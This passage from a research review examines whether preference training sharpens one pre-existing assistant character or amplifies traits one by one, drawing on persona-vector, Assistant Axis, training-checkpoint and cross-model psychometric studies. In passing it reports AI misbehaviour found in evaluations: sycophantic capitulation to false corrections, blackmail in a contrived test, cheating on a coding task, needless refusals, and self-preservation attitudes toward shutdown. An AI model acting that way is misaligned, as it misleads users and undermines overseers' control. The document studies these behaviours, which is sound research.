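That is 36% of the total rate of 0.25, and the remaining 64% comes from each character becoming politer. A researcher could not detect this from a single run, because politeness would rise at the same rate in both cases. With more than two characters, the calculation no longer holds exactly, because rewarding politeness might favor one character and rewarding bluntness another. Each run should still end near the profile of a character the reference model could already play, and a researcher can check this against profiles recorded before training.

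The table also shows why each trait needs several seeds. Even with two distinct characters behind the data, the spillover is at most about a quarter of the main effect, and some of it is less than a tenth. A single pair of runs could easily differ by that much by chance. Five traits with five seeds each would make 25 runs, which is feasible with small models. The experiment should also include a few runs on randomly labelled pairs, since any further training may shift a model's traits somewhat. It is fairer to compare runs when the rewarded trait has moved by the same amount than after the same number of steps, because some traits are easier to train than others.

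Best-of-N can serve as a control because selecting the politest of several answers from the reference model changes no parameters. Any rise in open-mindedness among the selected answers must therefore come from links between traits that the reference model already had. If a trained model of equal politeness shows a larger rise, training caused the excess, probably through shared parameters. This comparison works only on prompts where the reference model's answers vary in politeness, since otherwise best-of-N has nothing to select. If a whole character appeared on the other prompts after training, with the expected traits raised and the expected ones lowered, that would be strong evidence for single-character sharpening. The case for a single character would be very weak if only the rewarded trait changed on those prompts across repeated runs.

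## Are traits already linked before preference training begins?

The covariance rule implies that a preference-trained assistant can inherit linked traits from its reference model only if that model already links them. Otherwise, any spillover must come from the training itself.

Much of the research on links between traits examines a model's activations rather than correlating trait scores across its responses. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A trait often corresponds to a direction in this space, so moving the point in that direction makes the text ruder, for example, or more sycophantic.

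### How to extract a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced these directions in 2025 under the name of persona vectors. Despite the name, each vector stands for one trait and not for a whole character. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, apply the procedure to ten traits, the high and low ends of the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A separate language model writes five pairs of instructions, one of each pair calling for the trait and the other suppressing it, along with 40 questions that give the trait a chance to show. The model under study then answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector at a given layer is

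v = (average activation when showing the trait) − (average activation when suppressing it)

To check that the vector affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model answers the other half of the questions. This is called steering:

h → h + α · v

In tuned models, Feng and colleagues found that the "outgoing" vector raised the judged trait score from 45 to 98 out of 100 at α = 2 and lowered it to 23 at α = −1. Some traits hardly moved. "Dependable" started at 94, so it had little room to rise. "Self-interested" reached only 21, which they attribute to safety training.

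### When trait directions appear in pretraining

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) gave them text to continue instead. One prompt described a man called Alex as intent on causing harm, then began a sentence about what he would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. They used such prompts at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

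Working vectors first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion of 6.1 trillion tokens. At earlier checkpoints the model's text was incoherent or did not show the trait, so the directions may have formed before the method could detect them.

The four traits emerged at different times. The evil vector reached its full steering effect almost at once, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end of pretraining. In sample continuations from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, the highest scores were 90 for evil, 82 for impoliteness and 79 for sycophancy, but only 40 for humour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that a trait appears earlier if it is common in web text and simple to express.

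By the end of pretraining, steering with the evil vector raised the average evil score by 12.8 points from a baseline of 1.6. For sycophancy, the increase reached 42.5 points in a control experiment. Random directions of the same size and vectors built from shuffled labels had much smaller effects. Vectors from very early checkpoints could also steer the finished OLMo-3 assistant, after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning, although vectors from later checkpoints worked better. Results were similar for a second open model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its tuned version.

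This is good evidence that post-training did not create these four directions. The different starting times are weaker evidence about whether the traits are linked. A model may learn rudeness long before humour and still learn, by the end of pretraining, that certain characters are both rude and funny. Preference training depends on the state of the reference model, whatever order that model learned things in.

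One hint of a link is that the vectors for evil and impoliteness followed parallel paths through pretraining when plotted in two dimensions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the two traits' representations may be intertwined. Yet supervised fine-tuning weakened only impoliteness, while evil and sycophancy fell at the DPO stage. If evil and impoliteness belonged to one character, polite demonstrations should have weakened both. The comparison is rough, however, since evil even appeared to rise after supervised fine-tuning, probably because the trait is easier to elicit from tuned models.

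### Why a direction is not a link

Finding a direction for politeness in a base model shows that the model represents politeness, but not that polite characters in the model's text are also open-minded. The angle between the politeness and open-mindedness directions doesn't show this either, because traits can be correlated even if their directions are at right angles. For example, height and weight are at right angles on a chart, but taller people still tend to be heavier.

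The same point holds for activations. Suppose a researcher scores each response by how far its activation lies along a politeness direction p and an open-mindedness direction o, both of length one. Across responses, the covariance of the two scores is

Cov = pᵀ Σ o

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In two dimensions, take p = (1, 0) and o = (0, 1), which are at right angles. If the activations have a variance of 1 on each axis and a covariance of 0.6, the trait scores correlate at 0.6. Now take o = (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps strongly with p, and change the covariance to −0.75. The covariance of the scores is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0, so the traits are unrelated even though their directions overlap.

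The angle between p and o does matter for steering. Pushing an activation one unit along p moves it along o by the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Spillover would follow this cosine if preference training worked by adding something like a politeness vector, but would follow the covariance if training selected among the characters the model already plays. Measuring both quantities in the reference model could show which predicts spillover better.

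### How much do the directions overlap?

Most published cosines between trait vectors come from tuned models, and the results conflict. Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), though "nervous" and "careless" overlap, perhaps because texts about anxious people often mention lapses of attention. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also reports several nearly orthogonal directions for the Big Five. But *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) finds overlap between agreeableness and openness, and *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) finds overlap between extraversion and openness.

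In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, removing the overlap between trait vectors by forcing them all to right angles made steering much weaker, so the researchers separated only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The overlap evidently contributes to the steering effect.

Even the same trait can produce different vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each vector could raise evil in the other formats, but the cosines between them were all below 0.5. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil: steering with the dialogue vector led to more harm in the name of an ideal and hardly any sadism. Vectors for two different traits extracted from one format could therefore have a higher cosine than vectors for one trait extracted from two formats, which makes a single cosine hard to interpret.

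The Big Five are also poorly suited to finding links between traits, since psychologists derived them by condensing thousands of trait words into a few broad dimensions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) uses 385 traits instead. Its human data come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits count as linked if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. This measure is close to the covariance across personas that single-character sharpening relies on.

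For the model, the researchers extracted a vector for each trait from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and correlated every pair. The two tables, which cover nearly 74,000 pairs of traits, agreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.77. The two main dimensions of the model's vectors were warmth and competence, which psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another.

Part of this agreement comes from the method. To elicit cunning, for example, Geng and colleagues told the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, whom human raters had scored among the most cunning characters. A vector built from such characters will include their other traits too. On 220 traits for which both methods worked, leaving out the characters' names lowered the correlation from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still substantial. Similar word meanings could explain some of the rest, because any system that understands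 English will place "kind" near "warm". A stricter test would keep only pairs of traits with unrelated meanings. The model had already gone through post-training, so the result can't show when it acquired these links.

### The Assistant Axis

Lists of traits give only indirect evidence about characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each role was tested on the same 240 questions under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses into full, partial and no role-play. Averaging the activations separately for each role's full and partial role-play responses produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

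They subtracted the mean vector and ran a principal component analysis. Explaining 70% of the variance between roles took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. The first component was much the same in all three models, running from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The model's default behaviour, without any role, was close to the analysts' end, 3% of the range from the edge. On the next nine components it was somewhere in the middle.

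Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation in default behaviour minus the average over fully played roles. In the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71. Including vectors from both full and partial role-play may have made this component larger, because the model still identifies itself as an AI in partial role-play, which adds variation between AI-like and other responses.

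A separate analysis of 240 traits avoids that problem and found a similar first component, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. Four components explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven do in Llama. If the 240 vectors were unrelated, it would take well over a hundred in a space of this size. The traits are therefore not independent in these models' representations, although some overlap is expected because the list includes near-synonyms such as "flippant" and "irreverent".

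Moving a model along the axis also changes its behaviour, but its traits don't always change together. Pushing models towards the Assistant end made them less likely to comply when a prompt cast them as a harmful character. In another experiment, a model played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. The correlation between its position on the axis during the first turn and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. But much of a character's moral profile can't be inferred from how Assistant-like it is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

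### What the axis represents in base models

All of these role vectors came from models that had finished post-training, which might have tied the traits together. Lu and colleagues used two methods to look for the axis in base models.

For Gemma, the researchers passed the tuned model's role-play responses through the base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the tuned model's, and each role's vector was almost identical in the two models. This shows that the base model can distinguish the same characters when it processes their responses. But the tuned model wrote all the text, which determined the traits each character showed. The base model might have combined those traits differently if it had generated the text itself.

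The other experiment did use the base models' own text. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each steering strength. With steering towards the Assistant, more of the speakers in these completions were therapists and consultants, and fewer had a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. In Gemma they became less outgoing and less anxious, while in Llama they became less creative and curious.

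This is the best evidence here that a whole bundle of traits begins in pretraining. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly derives from helpful human characters and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. But a bundle of traits would also change if the axis were the sum of separate directions for kindness, calm and professionalism. Post-training could have combined those directions even if the base model never linked them.

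To test whether traits are already linked before preference training, researchers could steer a base model with the vector for one trait and score all the others. They could also count how often the traits occur together in the model's unsteered writing. Base models' questionnaire answers show only weak associations between traits, but questionnaires are an awkward test for models that only continue text. Either experiment should also include the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is usually the reference model for preference training.

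### Representations that are easy to find

Marks and colleagues cite the Assistant Axis as direct evidence that post-training selects a region of an existing space of personas. They also point out that sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into simpler features, usually still work on a tuned model when trained on its base version. But they warn that this evidence may reflect a streetlight effect. Representations that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find the reused ones, and the evidence will favour persona selection more than it should.

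The warning applies to most of the experiments on trait directions. Lu and colleagues drew up their lists of roles and traits with another language model, so they were unlikely to include a habit without a common name. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from base checkpoints and tested them in tuned models. This can show which directions survive tuning, but it cannot find new ones. Both methods would probably miss a new habit such as Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to answer "No" to simple sums. Trait-specific amplification is also most likely to be the right account of such habits, since they need not belong to any character. One could look for them by giving the base and tuned models the same text, finding the directions in which their activations differ most, and only then checking whether any known trait or character matches.

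## How do traits move from one training stage to the next?

Most published studies compare a base model with the finished assistant, so they measure the combined effect of every post-training stage. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need scores from the model just before that stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and just after it. These intermediate checkpoints are now available for several open model families.

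### From base model to finished assistant

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to six small base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and to their tuned versions. One questionnaire covers the Big Five and the other covers self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (which set how random the sampling is). The paper treats instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO as one step, so it can't show which of them caused a change.

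The researchers fitted a logistic regression that uses the six trait scores to predict whether a model is tuned. The coefficients were 1.48 for openness, −1.20 for neuroticism and 0.74 for agreeableness. These are changes in log-odds, although the paper describes them as shifts in standard deviations. With the other five scores held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in openness multiplies the odds that the model is tuned by about 4.4. The factor is 2.1 for agreeableness and 0.3 for neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ reliably.

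Tuned models' answers also varied less on every trait except agreeableness. The drop was 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation according to the paper's text, but 60–66% according to a figure caption. The test seems to pool all six models, so some of the drop could come from the tuned models becoming more alike. Sharpening, as defined here, requires each model's own answers to vary less.

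The most relevant result concerns links between traits. Han and colleagues regressed self-regulation on the Big Five, separately for base and tuned models:

| Trait | Coefficient in base models | Coefficient in tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | not significant | 23.33 |
| Openness | not significant | 15.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Agreeableness | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Neuroticism | not significant | −16.27 |

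These numbers are too large to be in standard deviations, so they are presumably points on the self-regulation questionnaire.

Noise could explain part of the pattern that suggests a single character is taking shape. Random error in a predictor shrinks its regression coefficient roughly in proportion to the share of its variance that is error. If half the variation in base models' conscientiousness scores were noise, and tuning removed most of it, the coefficient would nearly double without any change in the underlying link. A tuned model that simply chooses flattering descriptions of itself would also produce these signs. Sharpening can also succeed without leaving strong links in the finished model.

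### Separating fine-tuning from preference training

An older study, *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024), does separate the two stages. It introduced TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations that covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a manipulative and cynical outlook) and narcissism. Each question has four options, two that suit someone high in the trait and two that suit someone low in it. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers a "high" option.

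They compared Llama2-7B with two models built from it in 2023. Tulu2-7B-SFT was fine-tuned on the Tulu2Mix dataset, and Tulu2-7B-DPO then had preference training on the UltraFeedback dataset. They also trained a classifier to label text by trait and level. A dataset's balance on a trait is the percentage of examples labelled high minus the percentage labelled low. For preference data, it is the balance of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones.

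| Trait | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Balance in Tulu2Mix | Balance in UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 | 0.8040 | −0.0043 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 | 2.6997 | −0.0019 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 | −1.5647 | 0.0002 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 | −0.1695 | −0.0015 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 | −31.0685 | 0.0025 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −1.4 | −0.2562 | 0.0026 |
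| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | +0.6 | −0.0118 | −0.0009 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | +0.2 | 0.0946 | −0.0007 |

After SFT, seven of the eight traits moved in the direction of the data. After DPO only two did, but those changes are too small for their signs to mean much. The table shows both agreeableness and extraversion rising after DPO, but it uses only one of three prompt wordings. On average across all three, agreeableness fell by 0.6 and extraversion by 0.3.

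The SFT changes match the data better in direction than in size. Openness had by far the most lopsided data and moved least. Narcissism fell by 37.7 points although the data leaned slightly towards it, and psychopathy fell by almost 50 points although its data were imbalanced by only a quarter of a percentage point. Much of the apparent change could be the model learning to answer the questions, since Llama2-7B started at 57% for psychopathy, 46% for narcissism and 52% for agreeableness, close to the 50% that random choices would give. The drops in narcissism and psychopathy are therefore less clear evidence of spillover, in which dark traits fall because an agreeable character lacks them.

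The two datasets are harder to compare because the units for UltraFeedback are unclear. Its figures are probably fractions rather than percentages. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so one chosen response is roughly 0.0016% of the total, and 0.0002% for extraversion would be less than a single response. If the figures are fractions, the imbalance is 0.43 percentage points for agreeableness and 0.26 for psychopathy. These gaps between chosen and rejected responses are still small, but the one for psychopathy is as large as the imbalance in Tulu2Mix that went with a 50-point fall.

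The Tulu result also doesn't hold for every model that Lee and colleagues tested. Their appendix has scores for Mistral-7B, a fine-tuned version of it, and Zephyr-7B, which Hugging Face made from the fine-tuned version by DPO, also on UltraFeedback. Averaged over the three prompt wordings, the scores were:

| Trait | Mistral-7B | After SFT | After DPO (Zephyr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 73.8 | 73.7 | 67.2 |
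| Extraversion | 41.3 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Neuroticism | 18.2 | 23.1 | 40.0 |
| Openness | 70.6 | 64.6 | 56.2 |

Here, SFT did not change agreeableness, and DPO changed three of the four traits more than SFT did. Neuroticism rose by 12 to 21 points under every wording, although the classifier rated the chosen responses in UltraFeedback very slightly less neurotic than the rejected ones. Either neuroticism rose a lot without being rewarded, or the classifier missed what the data rewarded. The profile did not shift as a whole, because extraversion stayed the same while the other three traits changed. Nobody recorded the profiles of the characters that the fine-tuned model could already play, so it is unknown whether the result resembles one of them.

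Comparisons of early OpenAI models also found large changes. *RealBehavior* (2023) gave two Big Five questionnaires to text-davinci-002 and to text-davinci-003, which added RLHF. On one questionnaire, agreeableness rose from 2.89 to 4.20 on a five-point scale and conscientiousness from 3.25 to 4.67, while extraversion barely changed, from 3.55 to 3.57. The paper attributes this pattern to the training goals, since harmlessness is more related to agreeableness and conscientiousness than to sociability, which would make it trait-specific amplification. However, emotional stability also rose, by 0.50 on one questionnaire and 1.22 on the other, though the paper does not count it among those goals. The later model also chose the ends of the scale where the earlier one had mostly chosen the middle, which can raise several scores at once. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written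 Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) scored many traits across RLHF steps and model sizes, but none of the figures here come from that study.

### Why preference training sometimes changes little

The near-zero DPO changes in Tulu 2 have three possible explanations. The preference data may have contained no signal about these traits, the scores may already have been near their limits, or SFT may have fixed the model's character so firmly that later training could not change it.

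The easiest explanation to check is that scores were already close to a limit, which could apply only to the dark traits, at 7 to 12 under the wording used for the stage comparison. Tulu2-7B-SFT averaged 76 on agreeableness, and could have risen further, since GPT-4 and Claude scored 86 and 87 on the same test. Its extraversion score of 35 could have moved in either direction.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence that the signal was missing. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and saved checkpoints throughout both stages. At each checkpoint they asked 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. SFT changed these stances early and in line with its data. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5 in which 72% of the relevant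 examples are neutral, raised Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67% of the relevant examples are supportive, raised the probability of a supportive answer instead.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two standard datasets then had minimal effects. Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses held similar values and differed mostly in style. To test this, they generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then made one version of the data with the supportive answers marked as chosen and another with the opposing answers marked as chosen. The results show that preference training can change a model's stance when the chosen and rejected answers disagree. With the supportive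 version, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, raised it by 0.15.

But some of these "minimal" shifts are sizeable. With the standard UltraFeedback data, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. The probability of a neutral answer fell by 0.05 to 0.24 in all nine published combinations of three algorithms and three topics. Most of that probability shifted to support under SimPO and PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF), but to opposition on two of the three topics under DPO. One trait, a willingness to take sides, thus seems to have increased in every case, even though the paired answers hardly differed in stance. This may not be spillover, because raters could have preferred direct answers.

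The synthetic experiment doesn't test spillover either. Each version rewarded the same stance on all 11 topics, so no topic was left unrewarded for comparison. Training a model on immigration alone and then asking it about abortion would have been more informative.

On the synthetic data, DPO could still move the model after SFT had fixed its character. When the pairs favoured opposition to immigration, which was rare after SFT, DPO moved the model only part of the way. This resembles a character resisting change, but the exact solution also predicts a small change in anything that starts out rare. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also matters. PPO hardly changed the stance even on the synthetic data, but changed it more when Bhatia and colleagues lowered β, which sets the strength of the penalty. A stable profile may therefore be evidence of a strong penalty.

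Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait directions from the base model still steer later checkpoints. This is compatible with a fixed character but doesn't show one, because a model can remain able to express sycophancy while changing how often it does so.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

In OLMo 3, sycophantic agreement grew during preference training, although nothing visibly rewarded it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7B version 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in one of 11 ways (for example, "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake"). The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO, and the rate stayed at about that level through the final round of reinforcement learning.

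The preference data contain almost nothing like this test. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those, the user usually asks the assistant to add missing facts, and both responses comply.

The source of the responses turned out to matter. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller on this test. Training on these pairs alone produced 35% sycophancy, and swapping the labels produced 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. Writing s_C and s_R for the sycophancy rates of the teachers behind the chosen and the rejected responses, they found that

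ln(s_C / s_R)

explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. The ratio makes sense because DPO's implicit reward is itself a log-ratio of probabilities. Six other methods that contrast chosen with rejected responses had at least as strong an effect as DPO, whereas SFT on the chosen responses alone had less than half of it.

Blank and colleagues used a second family, Tülu 3, as a check. Its official DPO stage slightly lowered sycophancy, but sycophancy more than doubled when they kept the prompts and the starting model and had the two Qwen models write the responses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) audits sycophancy at released checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and its title suggests a less critical view of preference data. Both views could be right, since the Tülu result shows that the same stage can raise or lower sycophancy depending on which models wrote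 the responses.

These results are hard to reconcile with strict trait-specific amplification, because the rewarded responses do not visibly display the trait. Blank and colleagues tried to remove the signal by filtering out as many as 60,000 suspect examples, but this had little effect. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. If so, a dataset can have equal numbers of examples high and low in a trait and still shift that trait, so counting them, as Lee and colleagues did, can miss the signal. This weakens the case that UltraFeedback contained no signal.

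The result supports single-character sharpening less than one might expect. The pairs may have taught OLMo 3 to resemble Qwen3-32B as a character, including its sycophancy. They may also have rewarded a general habit, such as doing what the user asks, that turns into sycophancy under pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows that trait over 741 checkpoints from pretraining and post-training, cites earlier work in which base models seldom gave up a correct answer when merely challenged. A character that gives in so easily may therefore have been rare before post-training, which makes it less likely that post-training only selected an existing character. Blank and colleagues' 15 models could help settle this. If the student takes on a character, other traits on which its two teachers differ, such as warmth or caution, should follow the same ratio.

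### One multiplier or many separate changes?

Some studies cover more traits than this but measure something other than a model's default behaviour. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, gave models a short description of a person and a choice between two answers, then changed one attribute of the person, such as their tolerance for risk. The effect of an attribute is the resulting change in the log-odds of the first answer. With 57 attributes and three kinds of task, they asked how well a single multiplier g could predict every effect after training from the same effect before it:

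effect after = g × effect before

In OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Tülu 3, this rule worked poorly for SFT and well for DPO. Its error was 63–97% as large as the error from predicting no change for SFT, but only 22–31% as large for DPO. SFT changed the effects unevenly. In OLMo-3, it strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that small changes are easier to describe with one multiplier, but in OLMo-3 the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts.

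Neither hypothesis predicts this pattern. Suppose a model gives the bold answer 60% of the time when playing a risk-taker and 40% when playing a cautious person. A multiplier of 2 on the log-odds would change these to about 69% and 31%. The characters become more distinct and neither replaces the other, much as they would at a lower sampling temperature. The prompts specify the character, so the experiment can't show whether unrewarded default traits changed. It does suggest that DPO can change many responses together without selecting a persona.

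A model's answers also seem to narrow mainly during SFT. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers in 96 categories and found that, in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, SFT caused most of the concentration on a few answers. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little afterwards, and in Tülu 3 they slightly reversed the trend. Part of the SFT effect comes from base models learning to answer at all. Even so, the lower variability that Han and colleagues found in tuned models may come more from demonstrations than from preferences.

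*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked odd habits that Tülu 3 had picked up from particular parts of its SFT data. Some grew stronger through DPO and the final stage, and others grew weaker. They generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would strengthen and which would weaken. This variation fits separate traits better than a shared character, although a habit learned from one part of the data may not belong to any character.

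Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar comparison with much larger models in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026). The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models. The SFT-only and production versions scored similarly on refusing harmless requests, complying with harmful ones, cheating on a programming task and several other behaviours. The team had not expected this and warns that it may not hold for other model families. Production training includes several stages after SFT, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Still, it shows no sign that later training moved a large set of traits together.

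Even if SFT sets these behaviours, developers may struggle to remove an unwanted one by deleting the examples that show it. A follow-up post by Google DeepMind reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Blank and colleagues had the same difficulty with sycophancy in preference data. So in both stages, a trait can depend on more than the examples that visibly display it, and a developer who edits one trait's examples can't assume that only that trait will change.

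## Do traits rise and fall together across models, and how much of that is size?

Studies of training stages cover few model families and mostly short lists of traits. Comparisons of finished assistants cover more families and more traits, but they show only where each model ended up. If preference training sharpens a single character, one large component should explain much of the variation in traits across these assistants.

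### One factor behind 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a component of this kind. They put 24 models from nine developers through 904 scenarios, many of which apply pressure over several turns. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer, and mentions past fundraising success when the model objects. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and they averaged these scores for each of 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, power-seeking and privacy protection. A high score is always desirable, so a model with a high sycophancy score resists flattering people.

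Across all pairs of behaviours, 95.3% of the correlations were positive, and the mean was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second explained 7.8%. In random data of the same shape, the first component would rarely explain more than 14%. The first component's share largely follows from the average correlation, since it would be 55% if all 37 behaviours correlated at exactly 0.54. Near-duplicates such as "deception" and "strategic deception" probably increase this share.

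Only self-preservation had a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden read this as a possible tension between self-preservation and general alignment, but the loading is too small to be strong evidence. The behaviour shares only about 1% of its variance with the component, and with 24 models, chance could easily produce a correlation weaker than roughly ±0.40. The sign also runs against their reading. In their sample scenario, a user asks whether the model would like its kill switch removed, and an answer in favour of keeping it gets the top score. A high self-preservation score therefore means accepting shutdown, so a negative loading would mean that better-scoring models accept it slightly less.

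Petrova and Burden suggest that training on one property may transfer to others, as we would expect if preference training sharpens a single character. They also give the main alternative explanation, that developers apply similar training to all these objectives at once. Nearly all 37 behaviours are ones developers want from an assistant, so the list contains few unrewarded traits that could reveal spillover.

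Overall scores on their leaderboard depend heavily on the developer. The three Claude models score between 4.33 and 4.66, and the three Mistral models between 2.92 and 3.16. Among the six developers with at least three models, differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in overall scores, compared with about 25% if models were assigned to developers at random. The 24 models are therefore closer to nine independent cases. Even with nine random profiles, the first component would explain only about a quarter of the variance, so the factor is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But it would appear either if some developers trained harder on every objective or if some moved their models further towards one ideal assistant.

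### A shared component in questionnaire answers

Human personality questionnaires ask about many things that no developer is likely to reward, such as inner speech or friendships at work. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 of these questionnaires to 50 models. They scored each model on each questionnaire with a weighted sum of its items, using weights from that questionnaire's first factor. In a principal component analysis of the 45 scores, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second explained 12.0%. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 or below −0.5.

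To find out what the component meant, the researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. Under this instruction, models disagreed less on many items, especially those about imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score built from the items on which disagreement shrank correlated at 0.86 with the component. Three psychology interns, unaware of the hypothesis, then rated a sample of items on six properties. Models higher on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner life and less with socially desirable statements. High-scoring models therefore tend to claim feelings and admit faults, while low-scoring models tend to do neither. This explanation is partial, because the six ratings together accounted for only 22% of the variation in how items related to the component.

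Plisiecki and colleagues guess that the component comes from post-training, which teaches models to be agreeable and not to pose as human. An assistant character with both habits would fit the idea that preference training sharpens one character. But a model that had only learned to deny having experiences would also answer hundreds of items differently across dozens of questionnaires, so the component may reflect one trait measured 45 times rather than 45 traits moving together.

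Models from the same developer can differ widely on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. The standard deviation across all 50 models is about 4.6, so these gaps are 2.6 and 2.8 standard deviations. Plisiecki and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that developers deliberately aim for a position on the component. The Gemini gap also makes the component hard to equate with Petrova and Burden's factor, because the same two models score almost the same on their leaderboard, at 3.59 and 3.66.

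### Why another study finds five factors

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote new items about habits that language models are known for, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models came from 17 developers, and each answered every item 30 times. From 240 statements that the models rated on a five-point scale, Contreras extracted five factors:

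- responsiveness, or adapting to the user with structure and enthusiasm
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness, or caution and refusal
- boldness, or originality and confidence
- verbosity, or adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help

Responsiveness is a broad "good assistant" factor. Contreras wrote the items around 12 topics, and responsiveness included items from 11 of them. Guardedness was almost independent of the other factors, with correlations of 0.09 at most.

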